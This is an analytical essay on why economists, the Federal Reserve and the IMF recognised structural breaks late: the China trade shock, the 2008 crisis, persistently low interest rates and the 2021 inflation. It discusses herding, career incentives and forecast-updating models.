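Imports from China grew quickly in the 1990s and faster after 2001. The three economists began presenting their results in 2011, according to Planet Money's *Why economists got free trade with China so wrong* (2025), and their journal article appeared in October 2013. In a 2016 review, they still described their evidence as a challenge to the received wisdom. In April 2018, Noahpinion's *DeLong vs Krugman on globalization* called Krugman's revised account a "rapidly crystallizing conventional wisdom". On this evidence, broad acceptance came between 2016 and 2018, about sixteen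 years after China joined the World Trade Organization.

Krugman, who helped form the old consensus, writes that he and his colleagues rarely used methods that focus on particular industries and communities, and adds, "This was, I now believe, a major mistake." In partial defence, he says that nobody in the mid-1990s could have known how fast trade would grow or how large the American trade deficit would become. That is a fair excuse for the forecasts of 1995, but it doesn't explain why economists were slow to look again after 2001, when official figures showed imports rising sharply and factory jobs disappearing.

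Late data explain little of the delay, since trade figures appear within months and local employment figures within a couple of years. Inference took longer. Autor and colleagues found a statistically significant effect in data for the 1990s alone, which economists could have analysed by about 2003. But Jonathan Rothwell later estimated that the effect for that decade was 63% smaller, so such a study might not have persuaded many people. The 2001 recession and rapid productivity growth were other possible explanations for the job losses that followed. A careful economist could probably have made a strong case by about 2007. On that assumption, the delay consists of roughly two years of data lag, four of inference lag and ten of excess lag. Economists spent some of those ten years on legitimate checking, and critics found real problems.

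The two methodological priors probably account for most of the rest. Autor told Planet Money that economists had failed to ask the right questions and had less data and computing power than they do now. The lack of data and computing power is a less convincing explanation, because George Borjas and Valerie Ramey had already studied import competition by region in 1995.

Ridicule may also have discouraged younger economists from dissenting, though there is no direct evidence that it did. In *Economists on the Run* (2019, reposted by eesti.ca), Hirsh recalls that Krugman often called commentators who feared foreign competition "silly".

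Labour unions and politicians such as Ross Perot and Bernie Sanders had opposed freer trade since the 1990s. Their warnings were easy to dismiss because manufacturing employment held steady throughout that decade. A 2010 study also found no substantial effect on local labour markets from the 1994 trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. Economists finally changed their minds partly because of the new research and partly, in Krugman's view, because of the political shocks of 2016, when Britain voted to leave the European Union and Americans elected Donald Trump.

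Fortune (2026) reports that some economists now compare AI with the China shock. EIG expects AI to do less damage, because the most exposed workers are better educated and less concentrated geographically. The ten areas most exposed to AI have about 1.2 times the average exposure, while the ten most exposed to Chinese imports had 5.8 times the average. Comparing places could therefore miss harm from AI that comparing occupations or age groups would reveal, such as lower employment among young workers in exposed jobs. EIG's optimism also depends on displaced workers finding other work. Evidence from several past shocks suggests that educated workers do, but none of those shocks affected most office occupations at once.

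## 2003 to 2020: the financial crisis and the cost of dissent

Most economists overlooked a change in finance during the same years that they overlooked the towns hurt by Chinese imports. American lenders increasingly sold the mortgages they made instead of holding them until the borrowers repaid. Investment banks pooled the loans and sold claims on the payments, called mortgage-backed securities, to investors around the world. Many buyers paid with money they had borrowed for days or weeks at a time. If their lenders refused to renew those loans, the buyers would face the equivalent of a bank run, without the deposit insurance that protects ordinary banks.

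House prices began to fall in 2006, and on 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could not value their mortgage securities. In *Federal Reserve Policy Before, During, and After the Fall*, Blinder prefers that date for the start of the crisis, though he calls the choice a bit arbitrary. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, and a year later American unemployment reached 10%. The structural break has no exact date, because the new system grew over many years. Most experts did not accept that the system was fragile until the autumn of 2008, a year after the run began and at least three years after a few economists had described the danger.

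### Rajan's warning

Claudio Borio and William White gave one of the early warnings in 2003, at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. They argued that credit and asset prices could boom dangerously even while inflation stayed low. In August 2005 the same conference reviewed Alan Greenspan's record, a few months before he retired. The speakers included Raghuram Rajan, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF).

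Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, started from how fund managers are paid. A good year attracts more new investors than a bad year drives away, so managers gain more from taking risks than they lose. Investors also compare them with their rivals. A manager can therefore profit from a risk that rarely causes losses, which Rajan called a tail risk. Suppose a fund insures other people's loans for a premium of 1.5% a year, and has a one in 25 chance each year of losing half its money. On average it loses 0.5% a year, but in two decades out of three it never suffers the large loss, and the manager appears highly skilled.

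Managers can also protect themselves by buying what their rivals buy, since nobody then falls far behind. During a boom, copying rivals and taking hidden risks reinforce each other, because a manager feels safer taking a hidden risk when everyone else is taking it too. Low interest rates make these risks more tempting.

Rajan thought banks might not be able to steady the system as they had in 1998, when frightened investors moved their money into bank deposits and the banks lent it out again. Banks now sold most of the loans they made but often kept the riskiest part. They also relied on trading quickly to limit their losses, so a panic could make the banks themselves look unsafe. He still thought a "catastrophic meltdown" improbable, but more probable than before. He suggested that top fund managers keep perhaps 10% of their pay in their own funds until a year after they left.

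Donald Kohn, a Federal Reserve governor, replied the same morning. *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn 2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, which held that new financial products spread risk among more people and made the system sturdier. Kohn pointed out that output and inflation had been much steadier for twenty years, and that credit had kept flowing in 2001–03 even though share prices collapsed and defaults rose. He added that Japan, the industrial country that had suffered most from financial trouble, had kept the old bank-based system that Rajan thought safer. He also doubted that fund managers would gamble, because their employers planned to stay in business and had reputations to protect.

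The Week's *How an Indian predicted at Jackson Hole a future danger the world* (2026) repeats an account in which Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the warning misguided or "luddite".

Kohn's case was reasonable, but it assumed that 2001–03 had tested the financial system. Rajan had already argued that a shock to credit could do more damage than a fall in share prices, and that no credit shock had yet been large enough to test this. The long calm was also weak evidence. A financial system with a 1% chance of a major crisis each year has an 82% chance of going twenty years without one, and a system with a 4% annual chance still has a 44% chance. Someone who started out thinking the two rates equally likely should be only about 65% confident in the lower one after twenty years without a crisis. Two years before Kohn made his case, Stock and Watson had attributed around half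 of the calm to luck.

### What Federal Reserve officials knew

The Fed's rate-setting committee had discussed housing at length in June 2005. Some of its staff thought houses might be overpriced by up to 20%, while others said rising home values had made mortgages safer. Susan Bies, a governor, warned that lenders were repeating risky practices of the past, but by the end of the second day she was "not overly concerned" because banks had record profits and a large cushion of capital.

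In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, Greenspan's successor, told Congress that the trouble in subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit records) seemed "likely to be contained". On 7 August, two days before BNP Paribas froze its funds, the Fed's rate-setting committee kept its interest rate at 5.25% and named inflation as its main concern. It responded to the turmoil by cutting rates from September, and had reached 2% by the following April. But on 16 September 2008, the day after Lehman failed, the committee voted unanimously to stay at 2%, and in its statement it gave inflation as much weight as slower growth. It made an emergency cut three weeks later.

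Data lag caused part of the delay. When the committee met that September, the official figures showed output growing at an annual rate of 0.9% in the first quarter of 2008 and 3.3% in the second. Later revisions showed a decline in the first quarter. The economists who officially date American recessions did not announce until December 2008 that this one had begun in December 2007. Officials also knew little about firms outside the ordinary banks. In June 2008, three months after the Fed had helped rescue the investment bank Bear Stearns, a Fed supervisor told the committee that there were no hard figures on the run that had brought the bank down.

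The committee also gave little attention to what it did know, which bad data do not explain. In *What Were They Thinking?*, Golub, Kaya and Reay (2015) studied the committee's transcripts and the Fed's other documents, and concluded that officials knew about the relevant developments in finance but seldom discussed them. When Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund, nearly collapsed in 1998, the Fed arranged its rescue, and one governor said the committee ought to study the episode. According to the paper's summary on VoxEU, an economics website, the episode came up twice in the committee's meetings from 1999 to 2006, both times in passing. Between 1998 and 2008, 12 of the Fed's 14,253 public documents mentioned it.

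One of two explanations Golub and colleagues offer is that Greenspan and Bernanke both believed that nobody could reliably identify a bubble, that bursting one early might do harm, and that the Fed could limit the damage after it burst. The mild recession of 2001 seemed to confirm this, but the bubble before it had been in shares and involved much less borrowed money than the housing bubble. Greenspan and Bernanke had assumed in advance how much damage finance could do, which made studying the details seem less urgent.

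Their other explanation is the committee's routine. Members spoke in turn for about five minutes each, mostly from prepared notes, and then tried to agree on an interest rate. They worked from a staff forecast built on a model with little finance in it. At the September 2007 meeting David Stockton, by then the Fed's research director, said that much of what had happened in the markets "doesn't even directly feed into our models". Bank inspectors rarely attended, and members mentioned the inspectors' division only eight times in twelve years of meetings.

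Fligstein, Brundage and Schultz (2014), in *Why the Federal Reserve Failed to See the Financial Crisis of 2008*, blame economic theory more directly. They analyzed the transcripts of 2000 to 2008 with a topic model, a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "mortgage", "house" and "construction", and measures how much of each meeting concerns each group. The vocabulary of macroeconomics dominated throughout. The committee discussed housing, subprime mortgages and mortgage securities as separate subjects and never connected them.

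To foresee the crisis, officials had to connect several steps. Falling house prices would lead to defaults, which would lower the value of mortgage securities. Firms that had bought the securities with short-term loans would then be unable to renew those loans and would stop lending to everyone else. A standard macroeconomic analysis covered mainly the first step. It treated falling house prices as a loss of household wealth and a drag on construction, which implied a modest slowdown. Fligstein and colleagues found surprisingly little recognition of a serious collapse even after Lehman's bankruptcy.

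A topic model can show that officials discussed these subjects separately, but not why. Members who speak in turn for five minutes each would probably produce separate topics whatever theory they held, and there was no similar committee with different training to compare them with. Golub and colleagues doubt that abstract theory was the main problem, since the discussions were practical and members held varied opinions. Both accounts agree, though, that officials had most of the facts they needed but no habit of putting them together.

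Open dissent was also rare, at least among the Fed's governors in Washington. They cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, but only four after 1993, according to Calomiris (2020). The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks cast 72 from 1994 to 2013. Most presidents who dissented wanted higher interest rates, so more dissent would not necessarily have helped the committee see a financial collapse coming sooner.

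The collapse itself changed minds. In October 2008 Greenspan told Congress that he and others who had trusted lenders to protect their own shareholders were in "shocked disbelief".

### Conformity at the IMF

Rajan ran the IMF's research department when he gave his warning, but it had little effect on the IMF's own assessments. In 2007 IMF staff called Iceland's prospects "enviable", although the country's banks had grown from about the size of its yearly output in 2003 to almost ten times that. Iceland's three largest banks failed a year later.

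The IMF Independent Evaluation Office, which reviews the Fund's work and reports to its board, published its account of the failure in 2011. It described a cohesive group of macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline themselves and that rich countries were unlikely to have crises. These economists hesitated to challenge the American and British authorities, who had more data and large staffs of respected economists. The office also reported that units did not share information. The Fund described some of the risks in its report on global financial stability but did not include them in its annual reviews of the largest financial centres.

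Fear for careers made this worse. Several senior staff members told the evaluators that strong contrary views could "ruin one's career", and staff saw that nobody was penalized for a conventional assessment that turned out to be wrong. The office found no open pressure from the American government to change the message, but thought self-censorship was significant.

In a related survey, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Survey Evidence*, economists described their experience between 1999 and 2008. Of the 618 who said the question applied to them, 382 (62%) had felt at least somewhat frequently that their research and its conclusions had to match the IMF's views. Yet a majority, 399 of 724, agreed that the Fund's research allowed for alternative perspectives, while 301 disagreed. The office's companion study, *Management of IMF Research*, reports that almost two thirds of staff saw little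 incentive to collaborate across the institution. Cooperation was especially weak between the research department and the department that followed financial markets.

The IMF's staff disputed parts of this. They replied that they had cited many of the weaknesses in Britain and the United States but had misjudged how much these mattered to the whole system (IMF, 2011). The transcript studies found something similar at the Fed. The evaluators had concluded that missing data was not a core reason for the failure, since staff had ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and household debt. According to the IMF's *The Chairman's Summing Up* (2011), many of the Fund's directors disagreed and said that missing information had hampered judgements at the time. The evaluators have the better argument about the build-up of debt, which was visible in published figures, but the directors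 have a point about which firms would fail, because even the Fed didn't know that.

Interviews after a disaster are weak evidence of its cause. Staff who had missed the crisis had a reason to say that fear had kept them quiet, even though some of them had shared the consensus. But staff still complained of pressure from superiors after the crisis. *Staffers complain of 'undue influence' as IMF pledges safeguards* (Gold, 2022) reports an internal survey in which nearly one in five IMF staff said that superiors had "unduly" influenced their work.

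### Could anyone have known?

Some economists think the charge is unfair because crises are unpredictable. Robert Lucas argued in 2009 that economists will never be able to forecast sudden falls in asset prices. If economists could reliably predict that shares would crash next month, investors would sell at once and the crash would happen today.

This argument applies much better to the timing of a crisis than to its likelihood. Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson and colleagues tested this in *Predictable Financial Crises* (2020), using data on 42 countries since 1950. In normal times, a country had about a 7% chance of entering a financial crisis within three years. After three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, the chance was about 40%. The United States had such a boom in housing by the middle of the 2000s. An observer who knew these odds could not have predicted the month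 of a crisis, and should have expected a warning to be wrong more often than right. But 40% is far above the probability that Fed and IMF officials seem to have had in mind. In 2009, the IMF reached a similar result when it applied its early-warning system for poorer countries to rich ones. With data available in 2006, the system would have rated the United States, Britain and Iceland as high risks.

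In both of these exercises, researchers chose the warning signs after seeing the crisis. Hindsight also affects who gets credit for predicting it. If a thousand economists each have a 3% chance of predicting a crash in any given year for no good reason, about thirty of them will seem to have foreseen it whenever one arrives. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010) tested this using *The Wall Street Journal*'s surveys of forecasters. Those who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes had worse records overall, because people who often make extreme predictions are occasionally right.

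A better test of a dissenter is whether events followed the mechanism they described. Rajan does well by this standard. He warned of hidden tail risks, imitation among investors and banks running short of cash, all of which were central to the crisis. He emphasized fund managers more than the crisis justified, since many of the worst losses fell on banks, but he had also explained why banks might be no safer than before. Other famous warnings do less well. Many economists at the time, including those at the IMF, feared that America's trade deficit would cause a disorderly fall in the dollar. No such fall happened, and the dollar rose when the crisis came.

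The excess lag therefore arose mainly because officials put too low a probability on a crisis. In 2005 they could have treated one as a serious possibility and found out who held the mortgage securities, even though nobody could reasonably have expected them to announce a crisis then.

### Why a forecaster might follow the crowd

David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein had already modelled what the IMF's staff described. Their 1990 paper, *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how people who care about their reputations can ignore their own evidence even when nobody orders them to. In this behavior, called reputational herding, people stay near the consensus because being wrong alone hurts their reputations more than being wrong together.

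Suppose two economists, Anna and Carl, must each say in public whether a structural break has happened. Before they analyze the evidence, the chance of a break is 50%. Half of all economists are good and half are poor, and nobody, including the economists themselves, knows which are which. A good economist's analysis is right 80% of the time, and a poor economist's is right 50% of the time. Good economists study the same evidence in the same way, so they all reach the same answer, while poor economists make unrelated mistakes.

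Anna speaks first and says there has been no break. Carl's analysis says there has been one. If the audience assumes that both report what they found, then once the truth is known it will judge Carl as follows:

| What happens | Chance that Carl is good |
|---|---|
| Both are right | 65% |
| Carl is right alone | 53% |
| Both are wrong | 46% |
| Carl is wrong alone | 13% |

The last figure is so low because two good economists would have agreed. If Carl is wrong and Anna is right, Carl can be good only if his sound analysis failed and Anna was a poor economist who got lucky. The probability of that combination is 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The probability that Carl is wrong alone for any reason is 18.75%, so the chance that he is good, given that he was wrong alone, is 2.5 divided by 18.75, or about 13%.

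Carl has no reason to trust his analysis more than Anna's, so he puts the chance of a break at 50%. If he reports what he found, he can expect the audience to put his chance of being good at 33% on average, halfway between 53% and 13%. If he agrees with Anna, he can expect about 56%, so he agrees. Even if he had further evidence that the audience could not see, he would still agree unless it made him at least 88% sure of a break.

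An intelligent audience will realize that Carl copies Anna and learn nothing from his agreement. His reputation then stays at 50%, which is still better than 33%. Every later economist is in the same position as Carl, so ten experts can agree in public when the audience has heard only one analysis. This is how herding can cause excess lag.

The result depends on good economists making the same mistakes. If their errors were unrelated, the audience would put Carl's chance of being good at 62% when he was right and 29% when he was wrong, whatever Anna had said, so he would lose nothing by speaking up. The assumption of shared mistakes seems realistic for a profession whose members use the same data and models. The model also leaves out any special reward for being the only person who was right. That reward is sometimes large; Rajan, for example, went on to run India's central bank.

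### What happens to people who dissent

If forecasters herd to protect their reputations, those with more to lose should herd more. Owen Lamont tested this in *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (2002), using the forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment that *Business Week* collected each year from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. As forecasters grew older and better established, their predictions moved further from the consensus. This fits the theory, since a well-known economist can survive a mistake that might end a beginner's career. But the bolder forecasts were less accurate, so the young may have stayed near the consensus partly because it was usually a better guide than their own views.

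In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts* (2000), Harrison Hong, Jeffrey Kubik and Amit Solomon observed the penalty for dissent directly by following American stock analysts, who predict companies' profits, from 1983 to 1996. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs after inaccurate forecasts. Bold forecasts also put inexperienced analysts at greater risk, even compared with equally accurate colleagues, and inexperienced analysts stayed closer to the consensus. This is the best evidence that dissent is dangerous early in a career, but it is still a correlation. Brokers may have dismissed bold young analysts for faults that a measure of accuracy does not capture.

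Employers can also reward particular conclusions. After 2008, central banks bought government bonds and other assets on a huge scale to support their economies, a policy called quantitative easing. *Fifty Shades of QE* (Brian Fabo, Martina Jančoková and colleagues, 2021) compared 54 studies of the policy's effects on output and inflation. Central-bank researchers found larger effects than academics did. Almost all of the central-bank studies reported a statistically significant effect on output, compared with about half of the academic studies. Central-bank researchers who found larger effects on output had better careers afterwards.

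This pattern would appear if central banks promoted people for results the banks liked, or if their researchers had better data and the best of them found the true, larger effect. Fabo and colleagues can't fully separate these explanations, although their survey of central banks found that managers were often closely involved in research. The same doubt applies wherever an employer has a stake in the results, as AI companies do in research on the risks of their products.

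Academics have no such employer, but they need to publish. George Akerlof argued in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that leading journals prefer "hard" work, meaning precise models and clean statistical tests, to "soft" work on questions that may matter more. An economist who wanted to connect mortgages, securities and short-term lending before 2008 would have had to work across several specialities and rely on loose evidence, and such work is difficult to publish. Akerlof had met this difficulty himself when three journals rejected his most famous article, on the market for used cars. His essay offers no measurements, so its explanation of why economists neglected the subject is a hypothesis. The hypothesis fits the China shock, where economists had studied broad national groups and neglected towns.

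To show that incentives cause conformity, researchers need a case in which the incentives changed for an unrelated reason. This happened in 1993, when the Fed's rate-setters learned that word-for-word records of their meetings had been kept, and the Fed agreed to publish them after five years. Hansen, McMahon and Prat compared how newer and more experienced members spoke before and after the change, on the theory that newer members had more reputation still to build. Newer members prepared more thoroughly and discussed a wider range of economic evidence, but took less part in open debate. Concern for reputation therefore both helped and harmed what these experts contributed, though Hansen and his colleagues judged the helpful effect to be larger.

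### Do fields advance one funeral at a time?

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth gains acceptance when its opponents die and a new generation grows up familiar with it. If Planck's principle is right, the delay in recognizing a structural break could last as long as the careers of the people who built the old consensus.

Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They identified 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active, and compared their specialities with similar ones whose leading scientists had lived. An early death has little to do with where a speciality was heading, so the comparison is good evidence that the deaths caused the differences that followed. After a star's death, the star's collaborators published much less in the speciality. Scientists who had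 never collaborated with the star published about 8% more, and their additional papers drew on different earlier research and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

A dominant scientist can delay new ideas without blocking rivals. Few of the stars had enough control over journals or grants to keep rivals out, so outsiders seem to have stayed away by choice. They may have expected a hostile reception or thought there was little left to discover while the star was at work.

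The study does not confirm Planck's claim that established scientists refuse to change their minds. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested that claim in 1978 using British scientists' responses to Darwin, and found that age explained less than a tenth of the variation in how readily they accepted evolution. None of these career studies measures how long a profession took to recognize a structural break, so any estimate of how many years incentives add to the delay is a guess.

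Economists have often changed their minds before a younger generation replaced them. Robert Gordon accepted the new theory of inflation within a year of publishing a paper against it, and Paul Krugman was in his sixties when he called his old approach to trade a major mistake. Greenspan argued at 70, against most of his colleagues, that productivity was accelerating, and at 82 he admitted that he had been wrong about banks.

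## 2009 to 2024: falling interest rates and the return of inflation

The Federal Reserve cut its interest rate almost to zero in December 2008 and kept it there for seven years. For most of that time, forecasters expected the rate to climb back to its old level soon. They had only recently given up this belief when inflation jumped in 2021, and most then expected inflation to fall back soon.

### The return to normal that did not come

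In August 2010 the CBO expected short-term rates to start rising steadily in 2012 (Barr, 2010, *CBO ignores Treasury rally*). At the end of 2014 most forecasters expected the Fed's first increase in June 2015 (ThinkAdvisor, 2015, *What Forecasters Got Right, Wrong on Economy for 2015*). When June passed without an increase, they moved their forecast to September and then to December, when the Fed did raise rates.

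The Fed's own policymakers did no better, although they set the rate. Each December they gave the rate they thought would be appropriate at the end of each of the next few years. These are the median answers, in percent:

| End of | Forecast in 2014 | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2016 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.1 | | | 0.4 |
| 2016 | 2.5 | 1.4 | | 0.6 |
| 2017 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
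| 2018 | | 3.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

They made the same mistake about growth. In January 2011 most of them expected output to grow 3.5% to 4.4% in 2012, but it grew less than 2%. Kiplinger's *The Fed's Rate Forecast Is Too High* argued that the Fed's long-run interest-rate forecasts reflected conditions from 1960 through the 1990s, when growth averaged more than 3.5% a year and inflation 4.5%.

Nearly all forecasters had been overestimating interest rates since before the financial crisis. The CBO (2023) compared five-year forecasts of the rate on 10-year government bonds made between 1984 and 2018. On average, its own forecasts were too high by 0.9 percentage points, the administration's by 0.5 and those of a panel of about 50 private forecasters by 1.0. Forecasters had underestimated the forces pulling rates down, which may have included ageing populations and higher saving in emerging economies.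 Their short-term forecasts were better. The Cleveland Fed found in 2015 that forecasts one quarter ahead had become more accurate after the Fed adopted unconventional policies, probably because the Fed kept announcing that its rate would stay near zero.

### Secular stagnation again

The neutral rate is the interest rate that neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Economists usually measure it after subtracting inflation, but nobody can observe it directly. In 2003 Thomas Laubach and John Williams, both at the Fed, published a way to infer it from how the economy responds to actual rates. For example, when the Fed's rate is 0.1% and inflation is 1.5%, the real rate is −1.4%. If the neutral rate is 2%, the real rate is 3.4 points below neutral and output should soon boom. When years pass without a boom, the model lowers its estimate of the neutral rate. The Laubach–Williams estimate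 fell from a little over 2% before the crisis to near zero after it, with a wide margin of error.

In a speech at the IMF in November 2013, Larry Summers revived Alvin Hansen's term "secular stagnation" to describe an economy in which the real interest rate needed for full employment is lower than the central bank can reach. He pointed out that even the housing bubble had not overheated the economy before 2008, since inflation had stayed low and unemployment had not been unusually low. He suggested that the real rate needed for full employment might have fallen to −2% or −3% in the middle of the 2000s. With inflation at 2%, a central bank that can't cut its nominal rate much below zero can't reach a real rate of −3%.

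Laubach and Williams estimated how far the neutral rate had fallen, and Summers explained why the fall might last. By 2015 Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, was citing estimates of a low neutral rate to explain why rates would rise slowly. Fed policymakers lowered their median estimate of the long-run interest rate from 4.25% in January 2012 to 3.0% in December 2016 and 2.5% in June 2019. If the break came with the 2008 financial crisis, it took about eight years to be recognized.

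Robert Gordon argued in *Secular Stagnation on the Supply Side* (2015) that productivity had nearly stopped growing, while demand was almost adequate. Hansen's problem in the late 1930s had been the opposite, with weak demand despite fast productivity growth. American output had grown by 1.55% a year in the decade to 2014, half the rate of the previous thirty years, and Gordon predicted growth of about 1.5% a year for another decade or two. Output grew by nearly 2.5% a year over the next ten years.

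Forecasters had also adjusted too far to low interest rates. In early 2021 the CBO expected the 10-year Treasury rate to be 2.5% in 2026. By February 2026 it had raised that forecast to 4.1% (House Budget Committee 2026), and it expected 4.3% by 2028 (CBO 2026). The sequence resembles that of the productivity forecasts that overshot in 2004. Summers himself said in early 2023 that he doubted the economy would return to secular stagnation. Economists still dispute whether the neutral rate has risen much, because large government deficits and higher inflation could also explain the higher rates.

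### Could a careful forecaster have made these errors?

Interest rates are published daily and never revised, so none of the forecasters' delay was due to late data. This makes the episode an unusually clean test of how forecasters learn.

Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, studied forecasts of the rate on three-month government bills from 1981 to 2019. The average forecast for a year ahead was 0.7 points too high. To see whether a rational forecaster could have done this, they built one who treats the interest rate as the sum of a slowly drifting normal level and a temporary deviation:

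forecast h quarters ahead = normal level + ρʰ × current deviation

The deviation is multiplied by a factor ρ (rho) each quarter. If the current rate is 0.1% and the forecaster believes the normal level is 4% and ρ is 0.9, the forecast is 1.4% for a year ahead and 2.9% for three years ahead. If the rate is still 0.1% a year later, the forecaster can attribute this to more temporary shocks and issue nearly the same forecast again.

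The simulated forecaster doesn't know ρ or how much of each movement is permanent, and learns both from the data using Bayes's rule. It learns very slowly because quarterly movements carry little information about behaviour over decades. In simulations, it was still far from the truth after seventy years. Farmer and colleagues started their forecaster in 1951 with the belief that rates seldom move permanently, which was reasonable after a long history of fairly stable rates under the gold standard. Starting from that belief, it reproduced the main errors of the professionals.

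They searched for the initial beliefs that best fitted the errors, so they showed that reasonable people could have made these mistakes, not that forecasters actually reasoned this way. But they also found that a forecaster who started with no leaning either way would have made errors almost as large, which is evidence against the view that experts ignored something obvious. Much of the eight-year lag was probably inference lag, lengthened by a methodological prior that rates return to a stable normal level.

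### Estimates of potential output

Forecasts of growth and interest rates depend on estimates of potential output. After 2008, official institutions lowered these estimates year after year until the estimated output gap from the recession had disappeared, even though the economy had not caught up with its old trend.

Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ulate (2018), in *The Cyclical Sensitivity in Estimates of Potential Output*, asked whether such revisions carry any information. They examined how estimates from the Fed, the CBO, the IMF and the OECD responded to different kinds of shock. Changes in interest rates or government spending affect output only temporarily, so they should not alter estimates of potential output, but the estimates gradually moved in the same direction as output. Estimates should respond at once to a lasting change in productivity, but they took several years to do so fully.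 The estimates rose after oil shocks, even though those shocks persistently reduced output.

A simple statistical filter, in effect a weighted moving average of recent growth, reproduced nearly all of this. The official methods are far more elaborate and project labour, capital and efficiency separately, but their results resembled those of the updating rule that described productivity forecasters in the 1990s. An institution that learns this way will accept a real break late and will also mistake a long slump for a break.

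Coibion and colleagues used methods that try to separate lasting shocks from passing ones, and found that American output had fallen a further 5 to 10% below potential between 2007 and 2017. They warned that the Fed was about to restrain an economy with plenty of room to grow. Unemployment fell to 3.5% in late 2019 while inflation stayed below 2%, which partly supported their view. The pandemic then ended the expansion, so nobody can say whether the economy had as much slack as they thought.

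### Inflation in 2021

By 2020 the Fed had concluded that it had worried too much about inflation. That August it announced that it would let inflation run moderately above 2% for a while after periods below 2%, and would no longer raise rates merely because unemployment was low.

In January 2021 American consumer prices were 1.4% higher than a year before. According to the CBO's review, forecasters expected inflation of roughly 2% in 2022. On 4 February Summers warned in *The Washington Post* that President Biden's proposed $1.9 trillion relief plan could cause inflation of a kind not seen in a generation. He argued that output was about $50 billion a month below potential, while the plan would add about $150 billion a month. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the IMF, made a similar case two weeks later. Neither claimed certainty, and in March Summers gave one-in-three odds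 each to rising inflation, a recession caused by the Fed's response, and healthy growth.

Congress passed the plan in March. Inflation reached 4.2% in April, and the Fed's committee, in its statement that month, attributed the rise largely to "transitory factors". This was a sensible reading. Prices had fallen in the spring of 2020, which exaggerated the yearly increase, and used cars alone accounted for more than a third of June's monthly increase. Early jobs figures also made the economy look weaker than it was. Statisticians first reported 235,000 new jobs for August, then raised the figure to 483,000 within two months.

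In August 2021 Jerome Powell, the Fed's chairman, set out reasons to expect inflation to fade, including moderate wage growth and stable long-term expectations. But in October inflation rose to 6.2% and spread to more goods and services. On 30 November Powell told senators that it was probably time to retire the word "transitory". The Fed was still buying bonds to stimulate the economy, and it did not raise interest rates until March 2022. Inflation peaked at 9.1% that June.

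The table shows the latest yearly rise in consumer prices at each meeting, and the median forecasts that Fed policymakers made there for inflation over 2021 and over 2022. (They forecast a different price index, which usually rises a little more slowly.)

| Meeting | Latest inflation | Forecast for 2021 | Forecast for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1.2% | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| March 2021 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
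| June 2021 | 5.0% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| September 2021 | 5.3% | 4.2% | 2.2% |
| December 2021 | 6.8% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| March 2022 | 7.9% | | 4.3% |
| June 2022 | 8.6% | | 5.2% |

Inflation on that index was between 5.5% and 6% in both 2021 and 2022. Through September 2021, policymakers kept raising their forecast for 2021 but barely changed their forecast for 2022, because they had decided that the news had almost no bearing on inflation the following year.

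The delay was short compared with the 1970s. Consumer price data come out within weeks, so data lag mainly affected the jobs figures. An unbiased observer might have needed until about October 2021 to see that prices were rising broadly, which leaves perhaps five months of unnecessary delay before the first rate increase.

### Was the first view right after all?

Inflation fell from 9.1% in June 2022 to 3.0% in June 2023, while unemployment was 3.6% in both months. Summers had said in June 2022 that controlling inflation would take about five years of unemployment at 6%, or one year at 10%. Economists who had called the inflation transitory, such as Paul Krugman, argued that its fall without a rise in unemployment partly vindicated them. They reasoned that bringing inflation down should have required a slump if excess demand had been the main cause, whereas inflation caused by shortages would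 fall as supply recovered.

In 2023 Blanchard, one of the early dissenters, published a study with Ben Bernanke. They attributed most of the early surge in inflation to energy and food prices and to shortages of particular goods. They attributed little of it to an overheated labour market, though they expected that effect to last longer. Summers and Blanchard had therefore been right about the danger of inflation, but the overheating they had emphasized explained only part of it.

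Those who called the inflation that began in 2021 "transitory" were only partly vindicated, because the Fed raised its rate from near zero to more than 5% in the meantime. Expectations of inflation may have stayed low only because people saw the Fed act. Most people had also taken "transitory" to mean months, and the inflation lasted more than two years. By the end of 2023 consumer prices were about 17% higher than in January 2021, whereas inflation of 2% a year would have raised them by 6%. The optimists badly underestimated the size of the inflation, but they were right that it was not a structural break. However, in January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office still did not expect inflation to get close to 2% until 2028.

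### Testing for under-reaction

As in 1930, a run of revisions in one direction can come from under-reaction or from bad luck. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, devised a test that can tell the two apart if there are enough forecasts. It relates each error to the revision that came before it:

outcome − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

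If forecasters use news fully, b is zero, because a revision can't predict the remaining error. If b is positive, an upward revision tends to be too small. Suppose the average forecast gives a weight G to what the news implies and the rest to the old forecast:

new forecast = G × fully informed forecast + (1 − G) × old forecast

Rearranging gives b = (1 − G)/G, so G = 1/(1 + b).

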